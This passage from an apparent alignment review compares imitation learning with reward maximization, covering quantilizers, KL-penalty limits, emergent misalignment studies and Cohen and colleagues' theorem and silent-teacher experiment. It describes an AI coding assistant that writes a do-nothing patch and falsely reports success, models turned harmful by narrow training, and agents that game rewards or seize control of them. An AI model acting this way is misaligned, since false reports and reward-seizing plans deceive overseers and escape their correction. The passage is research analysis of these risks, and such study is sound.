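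Log-loss controls this chance because it adds up over the steps of a demonstration. An imitator that slips once in a thousand decisions gives a 1,000-step demonstration a probability of only 37%, which costs it about one nat. Longer demonstrations therefore penalize the same slip rate more. If B is the largest possible total reward for the task, N the number of policies the imitator could have learned and n the number of demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator falls short of the human by at most

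8B ln(2N/δ) / n

With a million possible policies and δ = 5%, 14,000 demonstrations keep the shortfall to about 1% of B, regardless of how many steps the task takes.

The result requires that the developer use log-loss and that the human's policy be among those the imitator can learn. The imitator must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, or N grows rapidly with the length of the task. Finally, the total reward must have a fixed limit. If every step can earn a separate reward, B and the shortfall both grow with the length of the task.

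Human behavior also varies, which makes imitation harder. For variable experts, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the gap between imitator and expert didn't widen as tasks got longer. Results for language generation were mostly similar, with some complications.

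The condition about the human's policy is the least plausible one for a language model trained on much of what people have written. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens when this condition fails. They measure how far the model's distribution over whole responses is from the human one. Even if some available model is very close, next-token training can pick another whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the response. They prove that no training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this in general. Another statistical method can avoid it, but requires too much computation to be practical.

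Compounding error in language models depends partly on how well the model can represent human behavior. Longer outputs would cause little trouble for a model that could represent it exactly, but a less capable model may drift further from human behavior with every token.

### Continuous actions

The result for fixed experts also assumes that the imitator nearly always chooses exactly the human's action. This is possible if the actions are words or button presses. But a motor command for a robot arm is a real number, so an imitator will almost always miss it by a little.

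Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such small misses can grow exponentially. Their systems look harmless, since the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. They nevertheless construct tasks on which every imitator of a simple kind can end up with an error of at least a constant times

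min(1.05ᵀ εₙ, 1/(ML²))

Here εₙ is the error that n demonstrations allow on the expert's own path, while L and M limit how sharply the imitator's actions can change from one state to the next. "Simple" means that the imitator reacts smoothly to the current state and that any randomness it adds is the same in every state. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200, although the second term caps this growth.

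In the proof, the learner faces two possible worlds. Each has an expert whose behavior is stable in that world but would be unstable in the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which world it is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds but would imitate the expert poorly. If the learner does try to imitate the expert well, small errors grow in at least one of the worlds.

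Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated such a system. The learned policies produced smaller errors at first than sending random commands or none, but larger errors in the end.

The bound need not hold for more complicated imitators, or for simple ones if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough. One popular technique is action chunking, in which a robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends both action chunking and more varied demonstrations.

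*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that robots that decided at every step, but based each decision on an older state, did about as well as robots that used chunking, so making fewer decisions does not explain why chunking works. Chunking also only slows the growth of errors in the worst case. If the system is unstable, so that disturbances grow unless corrected, then according to Simchowitz and colleagues no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth.

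### A robot that can copy only the failures

An imitator can also go wrong on its first action, without any chain of errors. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a human teaching a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can fail almost exactly as the human does.

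By many natural standards, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time. Always failing gives it a KL divergence from the human of ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. Any chance of a slow success makes the divergence infinite, because the human never stacks slowly. A judge who sees equal numbers of human and robot attempts could identify 97.5% of them correctly if the robot always fails, and all of them if it always stacks slowly. Log-loss is infinite for every policy because none can reproduce the human's fast successes. If the developer excludes those demonstrations, the robot has only failures to copy.

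The human wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which he never does himself. Christiano concluded that people shouldn't even want a guarantee that an imitator will do only what they would do.

The coding assistant could end up in a similar position if it can't find the bug. In 70% of the demonstrations, a programmer changes the code and then reports that the program works. The assistant can copy the report perfectly but only the appearance of the change, so it may write a plausible patch that does nothing and then announce success.

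Humans make a false report once in a thousand repairs, but this imitator might do so more than half the time, even with no approval model to exploit. Running the tests would help, because the demonstrations show that when tests fail, people almost always keep working or admit the failure.

Christiano's most obvious solution was to return to maximization. The robot could infer the human's goal from his behavior and pursue it, or choose the actions that a rater would score highest as reproductions of the intended behavior. A sensible rater would prefer a slow success to a perfect copy of a failure. But the robot would then be searching for actions with high scores, so the rater's errors would matter again. Christiano called maximization the only response that people really understood at the time, though he still thought it worth trying to repair direct imitation. His game with Hugh, Arthur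 and Eva addresses the problem with direct imitation, since Hugh would learn to stack the blocks slowly.

### Copying the planner behind the actions

Even a capable imitator has to predict what the human would do in situations that no demonstration covers. Wei Dai pointed out that people pursue goals, so predicting them well in a new situation seemingly requires the same kind of planning. Rohin Shah expected present methods to extrapolate in some way that the human wouldn't. For example, an imitator that encounters a kind of resource absent from its data might acquire it, leave it alone or burn it so that nobody could have it. Shah preferred an imitator that detects when it is uncertain and watches or asks the human before acting.

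Krueger develops the worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* A flexible model that favors simple explanations should learn something close to the process behind human decisions, which includes planning, but it is unlikely to learn that process exactly. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, or care only up to a point about getting more of what he wants, and the imitator might learn to plan without that limit. It might then seek resources or control because they are useful for almost any goal.

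Demonstrations may not show how far ahead a planner looks. If every task in the data takes an afternoon, a planner that looks one day ahead and one that looks ten years ahead might make the same choices. Their choices would start to differ only when someone gave the imitator a longer task.

Krueger acknowledges that the mistakes might be harmless and that developers could choose models that are poor at planning. He also says he is quite uncertain how much the problem matters.

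Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever behaved like a perfect optimizer, and that a predictor has to explain the whole dataset. An explanation in which people act like people in most contexts and like perfect planners in a few would be oddly complicated. A wrong explanation also gains nothing from resembling the right one, because training scores each by how well it fits the data.

This is a good answer to the extreme version of the argument, in which the imitator plans to take over the world to make sure it finishes its work. It is a weaker answer to the case of a planner that differs from a human only in situations the demonstrations don't cover, because no demonstration is inconsistent with such a planner. This planner would probably be less dangerous than a perfect optimizer, but testing it on ordinary tasks could not show how much less.

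### Narrow training that changed unrelated behavior

Experiments with language models show that an imitator can generalize far beyond its demonstrations. In a 2025 study described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues took models that had already learned to be helpful and harmless and trained them on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

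This was supervised training on examples, with no reward model and no search for actions that would win approval. In the controls, training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The flaws alone were therefore not enough, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant in the examples gave people flawed code for no good reason.

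Later work produced the same effect with ordinary text. According to a summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports all cause it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The change to the model can be as small as a single "rank-1 adapter," which adjusts the model's internal calculations along one direction.

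*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives rates for Llama-3.3-70B trained on risky financial data. The researchers then tried to repair the model by steering, which means pushing its internal activations in a chosen direction while it generates text. They took a direction associated with honesty from the original model and tested two ways of applying it.

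| | Original model | After training on risky financial data | After steering toward honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% | 20.8% and 24.2% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.6 and 60.9 |
| Score on an honesty test | 56.3% | 46.2% | 74.6% and 79.4% |

Steering made the model more honest than it was originally, but at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned, so the damage was not limited to a tendency to lie.

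In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the severity of emergent misalignment varied from one question to another. They could partly predict which questions would show severe misalignment by looking at the model's internal activations before the narrow training. They also tried different training schedules to find a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better behaved, and found no strong example.

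These results cast some doubt on premise 5, although the models' behavior may still be within the human range. Someone who knowingly gives customers dangerous code might well be unpleasant in other ways, so the models' answers could be a reasonable prediction of what such a person would say. But a developer wouldn't choose such a person as overseer. If an honest overseer wrote the same code out of ignorance, the demonstrations could look identical, and an imitator might treat his mistakes as evidence of bad character.

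The experiments probably exaggerate the risk from ordinary demonstrations, because their narrow datasets were deliberately bad. The models had also already gone through safety training, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect as an erosion of that training. If so, the models may have learned some of the behavior that emerges from human text before the safety training.

### Errors that no search selected

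Defenders of imitation can accept all this and still argue that an imitator's errors are less dangerous than a maximizer's. Wei Dai gave this answer when Shah asked why predicting a human's actions would be safer than predicting their approval. Both predictions will be wrong in some cases, but a system that only predicts what a human would do is less likely to optimize so hard that it reaches situations where its predictions fail, and its errors aren't selected for fooling the overseer.

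The difference between an imitator and an approval maximizer is large if harm requires a rare and specific action. Suppose the imitator spends 368 steps outside the range of human behavior and picks each action at random from 1,000 possibilities. If a particular sequence of three actions would corrupt its recorded ratings, it has about a 1 in 3 million chance of producing that sequence. An approval maximizer that found the sequence would keep using it, but imitation would not make the sequence more common.

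The imitator is less safe when exploits are simple. If one of the 1,000 actions would corrupt the ratings, the same imitator has a 31% chance of taking it before the task ends.

Selection matters even less where almost any odd action is harmful. A car that drifts off the road can kill a pedestrian whether or not the error was selected to fool anyone. Much the same is true of a surgical robot, or an assistant that can change a company's only copy of its records. If one odd action in ten does lasting damage, an imitator that takes 20 odd actions has an 88% chance of doing some. In these settings, how often the imitator departs from human behavior and whether anyone can stop it matter more than whether its errors were selected.

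The reply also assumes that errors nobody selected are random, but they need not be. The false report that follows a useless patch looks convincing because it resembles the true reports in the demonstrations. Training a model to imitate human work can therefore produce errors that an overseer finds hard to spot, even though it never rewards fooling him. Emergent misalignment is more worrying because a model that has learned a harmful tendency can show it in many unrelated conversations, so its errors may be harmful in similar ways. Krueger's imperfect planner, if it exists, could even coordinate such errors. Neither emergent misalignment nor the planner would need training against the overseer's ratings.

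A longer search makes a maximizer more likely to find its model's worst errors, whereas more demonstrations generally bring an imitator closer to the human, provided that the demonstrations are good and the imitator can represent the human's behavior.

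## Whether staying close to an imitator keeps unusual actions out

Most language models in use combine imitation with a search for high scores, since developers optimize them for reward but penalize KL divergence from the base policy. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy near responses like those the reward model was trained on.

Ideally, a maximizer kept close to an imitator would retain its skill but take strange actions as rarely as the imitator does. How well this works depends on how the developer limits the maximizer's distance from the imitator and on how accurate the imitator is. A perfect imitator is the easiest case to start with, because staying close to it means staying close to the human.

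### Capping how much likelier an action can get

Best-of-n makes any action at most n times as common as it is under the base policy. With 1,000 candidates, something that humans do once in a billion decisions therefore happens at most once in a million, however highly the reward model scores it. As Wahi notes, best-of-n can also only choose among actions the base policy produced, so an action that no human would take stays impossible.

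Jessica Taylor proposed an agent with a similar cap, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. Her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained the idea in a 2015 announcement, *New paper*. The agent ranks actions by predicted score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as human actions weighted by how often people take them. With q = 1 it is an imitator, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximizer.

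Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely, and all others drop out. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, which is never below zero, and π is the quantilizer's policy, then

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a)

On average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times as much harm as the human. The developer doesn't have to know what the harm is, because the proof works for any c. The table applies the method to the coding assistant and the failing program.

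| q | Chance of a false report | Chance of a real fix | Average H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0.1% | 70% | 7.30 |
| 10% | 1% | 99% | 7.93 |
| 1% | 10% | 90% | 7.30 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy with this kind of guarantee. If a developer knows only how much harm humans do on average, the only way to guarantee at most 1/q times as much harm is to make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is for humans. The quantilizer gets the highest predicted score possible within that limit.

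The guarantee is useful only if humans rarely cause the harm in question. *When to use quantilization* argues that this is a reasonable assumption, because people may leave some failures out of a reward function but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

According to MIRI, quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and the earlier ten-step exploit shows how that can happen. If humans take each step one time in ten, they complete the exploit once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chose each step separately could complete it every time, because it could make each step 10 times as likely. If it chose among whole plans instead, it would complete the exploit at most once in a billion attempts.

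An agent that only has to do well enough might build a maximizer to do the work for it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if handing a decision to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution.

### What a KL limit allows

A limit on KL divergence is looser because it restricts an average. Suppose humans do something with probability r, and the optimized policy does it with probability s. The cheapest way to get from r to s is to multiply the probability of every action that counts as doing it by s/r, and the probability of every other action by (1 − s)/(1 − r). Any unevenness within either group only adds to the divergence, which is therefore at least

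s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln[(1 − s)/(1 − r)]

For a one-in-a-billion action and s = 1/2, the first term is half of ln(500 million), or about 10.0, and the second is half of ln(1/2), or about −0.35. A policy can therefore behave exactly like a human half the time, take the one-in-a-billion action the other half, and stay within 9.7 nats of the human.

The 10-nat limit applies to the average over actions, so a few actions can exceed it if the rest add almost nothing. An action can therefore become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the imitator. That factor would be the maximum if each action had to meet the limit separately. The table shows the highest probability that each limit allows.

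| KL limit | Humans: once in a thousand | Humans: once in a million | Humans: once in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

Limiting divergence does little to keep out rare actions, because the divergence needed to make an action likely grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Choosing the best of 60,000 candidates also gives a divergence of about 10 nats, but it would raise the probability of the one-in-a-billion event to only 6 in 100,000. Two policies with the same divergence can therefore differ greatly in how often they do something unusual.

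The table shows what a limit permits, but an optimizer's behavior also depends on the scores. If the objective subtracts β points for each nat of divergence, the best policy multiplies each action's human probability by exp(M(a)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The same rule explained why the robot opened the wrong drawer more often. With β = 1, the coding assistant makes the false report 0.4% of the time. If the model gave the false report a 20 instead of a 9, that would rise to 99.6%. The change wouldn't affect best-of-n or quantilizers, which use only the order of the scores.

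Very small KL limits restrict how often a policy misbehaves. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies Pinsker's inequality, under which the rate of any behavior can change by at most √(KL/2). A limit of 0.02 nats would keep the rate of unsafe answers within 10 percentage points of the base policy's. The formula above gives a tighter bound for rare events, but the same limit would still let a one-in-a-billion event happen about 0.15% of the time.

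The bound also holds only in the setting where the developer measured the divergence. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* analyzes training in which the penalty compares the two models with a guardrail in place, so the bound doesn't cover plain chat without one. A model's parameters can also change a great deal while barely increasing the penalty, if the changes hardly affect its answers to the training prompts.

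KL divergence is still a better choice than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. A limit of 1% on this distance would let a policy take any action 1% of the time, even one that no human would ever take. A finite KL limit rules that action out if the base policy is a perfect imitator.

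### Small chances of an enormous score

Heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty ineffective because the penalty responds to the size of scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a very high score t and raising the probability that a response scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses then contribute at least c points to the average, since each scores more than t. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. As t grows, c/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence falls toward zero.

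Suppose a score exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5), like the power-law errors in the earlier table, and let c = 10:

| Score to exceed | How often the base policy exceeds it | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once in 100,000 | 10% | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | Once in 32 million | 1% | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | Once in 10¹⁵ | 0.001% | 0.0002 |

In every row, the average score rises by 16.5 to 16.7 points. The policy in the last row behaves like the base policy in all but one of 100,000 cases, so its true quality is practically unchanged. The construction fails with normally distributed scores because the logarithm grows with the square of t, so aiming for a higher score moves the policy further from the base policy.

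Kwa and colleagues also state a reassuring result for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average quality of the best policy without limit. This is true for normal errors but not for every light-tailed distribution. Suppose quality is normal with standard deviation 1 and errors are exponential with mean 1. As the penalty falls toward one point per nat, average quality rises only to 1. With a weaker penalty than that, there is no best policy, because a policy can always raise its score through errors by more than the penalty increases.

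Kwa and colleagues used an automated search to find token sequences that a real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, scores highly. The best sequence scored only about 2 points above Llama 7B-chat's average, and Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that used the sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points while its KL divergence from Llama rose to 13 nats. That is very little reward for so much divergence, though the search could not cover all possible sequences.

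Capping the scores also prevents the problem, because a response that appears once in 100,000 cases can't add much to the average if no response can score above 10. But a cap can introduce a new error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

Kwa and colleagues show that these policies exist, but not that training will produce them. Their reassuring result also doesn't cover errors that depend on quality, which are the likely cause of observed overoptimization. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

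### What a learned imitator cannot rule out

Real imitators are learned, and a policy can be close to a learned imitator while doing things the human would never do. Cohen and colleagues show that this problem remains even if the imitator learns ideally.

Their imitator is Bayesian. It considers every computer program that might describe how the humans choose their actions and gives a program of L bits an initial weight of 2^(−L), so simpler programs start with more weight. It then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts the demonstrations, and its own prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

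The following argument applies when something happens for the first time, such as the coding assistant's first job on a program with more than a million files.

1. Take any program that describes the humans, and make an altered version that behaves identically until the new event and then pursues the highest possible reward.
2. The altered version is longer by at most Δ bits, which describe the event, the reward function and a search for a good plan. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
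3. Until the event, both versions make identical predictions, so no demonstration can change the ratio of their weights.
4. Since every program has an altered version, the altered versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking plan at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability it would have if the agent were certain to follow it.
5. An optimizer that adopts the plan has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however many actions the plan involves.

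If Δ were 100, an imitator that sampled its actions might follow the plan only once in 10³⁰ tries. An optimizer could follow it every time while staying within 69 nats of the imitator. The result is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view that a pure imitator is very unlikely to take over, because the small probability it gives the plan is harmless until an optimizer amplifies it.

The paper's Theorem 1 states that when a new event occurs, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward while staying within a fixed limit on KL divergence from the imitator. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward function and a number that sets the search's target. It doesn't depend on how well the humans behaved or how long the plan lasts.

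### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the theorem either. More data helps only because, as simple events occur, the simplest one that hasn't yet occurred takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the time elapsed and the logarithm of that logarithm.

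The proof uses the fact that reaching a given step for the first time is an event, and that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. An agent that has taken a million steps has never reached step one trillion, and "step 10¹⁰⁰" is hardly longer to write. Cohen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since they still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

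The theorem implies a practical danger only with further assumptions. Getting nearly maximal reward must be harmful, for example because the agent can do it only by seizing control of its own reward. The agent must be capable of finding such a plan, and training must lead it to that policy, since the theorem shows only that the policy exists. Neural networks must also, like the ideal imitator, assign some probability to simple behaviors they have never seen.

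The size of Δ matters too. Cohen and colleagues describe its fixed part as small, with code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but they don't calculate its size. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the theorem would guarantee that a harmful policy exists within 693 nats, but not that one exists within a limit of 10 or 20.

However, the relevant limit covers the agent's whole lifetime. An allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens. An agent with a lifetime limit could also imitate humans until something new happened, and then use its whole allowance.

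### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and the agent wrote the teacher's. A second model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

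Mixtral also served as the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty per token, but either it stopped restraining the agent once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, or the agent never learned anything. They then built in a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, which the agent could distribute freely. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

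The agents learned to say nothing, though they could have learned to be pleasant teachers. Their silence led the student to say nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5.

The agents with 20 nats used much of their budget in the first few lines. Once the silence was established, Mixtral also assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. The agents with 10 nats used almost their entire budget on the same change but only partly succeeded.

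GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized teacher:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| The 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

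When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, the share of empty lines stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Although the allowance per token had halved, agents that had switched to silence could stay silent for longer. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence, because behavior can undergo a lasting change even when the divergence per token is small.

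This failure is modest, since a silent teacher isn't very dangerous. The experiment shows that an optimizer can turn a rare, simple behavior of an imitator into its standard behavior while diverging only slightly from the imitator. It doesn't show the agent waiting for an unprecedented event. It also doesn't confirm that high-reward plans are simple because they maximize reward, since silence would be simple under any reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and the training method were too weak to test the theorem directly.

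They also argue that the 10-nat agents had moved further from human behavior than from Mixtral. A policy that always shows some behavior is within 10 nats of the human only if humans show it in at least one in about 22,000 conversations, and they find it implausible that teachers are silent that often. But they did not measure how often real teachers are silent, and the argument works only if the agent is silent in nearly every conversation. If it were silent in only half of them, it could stay within 10 nats even if humans were silent in one conversation in two billion. The 10-nat agents were only moderately successful at keeping silent, so this part of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

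### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose regularizing to a more cautious imitator. It keeps only the most plausible descriptions of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help.

Suppose the imitator has three equally plausible descriptions of a programmer (the numbers are invented):

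| Action | Description A | Description B | Description C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 70% | 60% | 75% | 68.3% | 60% |
| Make a partial fix | 25% | 30% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Report a failure | 5% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Delete the user's files | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models' predictions, so an optimizer could delete the files every time and diverge from the imitator by about 5 nats. The cautious imitator gives deletion zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite, and it asks for help 15% of the time.

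If the imitator keeps the true description, it never gives an action more probability than the human does, so any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the human. The developer can make the imitator very likely to keep the true description by having it discard fewer descriptions, but the descriptions it keeps will then disagree more, and it will ask for help more often.

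Even with this remedy, a KL limit has the same weaknesses as it does with a perfect imitator. The limit excludes anything the human would never do, but if the human would take an action once in a billion decisions, a limit of 10 nats still lets an optimizer take it half the time. To keep such actions rare, a developer would also need a much tighter limit or a cap like the quantilizer's.

Asking for help also has drawbacks, though it should become less frequent. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. This still allows many requests. If the probability at each step were one over the square root of the number of steps so far, there would be about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

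The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate it is an open question. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they hesitate to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is good reason to think it covers all the important possibilities. When they published the paper at a 2025 conference, they still described the remedy as a theoretical alternative.

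In an online discussion of the work by Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes fool a classifier. The reader suggested checking whether a response looks normal in summary as well as token by token, since a strange policy whose individual tokens look normal may still have a strange summary.

Another objection was that the plan works only until someone wants an AI system to do what people can't. A second participant replied that if we can judge a new situation from past rewards, we should usually be able to tell from past behavior what is normal there. The objector answered that past rewards can guide us in more situations than past behavior can, since a person can sensibly reward a system for curing malaria even if it takes steps that person would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues partly concede the objection, since they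 expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level but not the best that a superhuman system could achieve.
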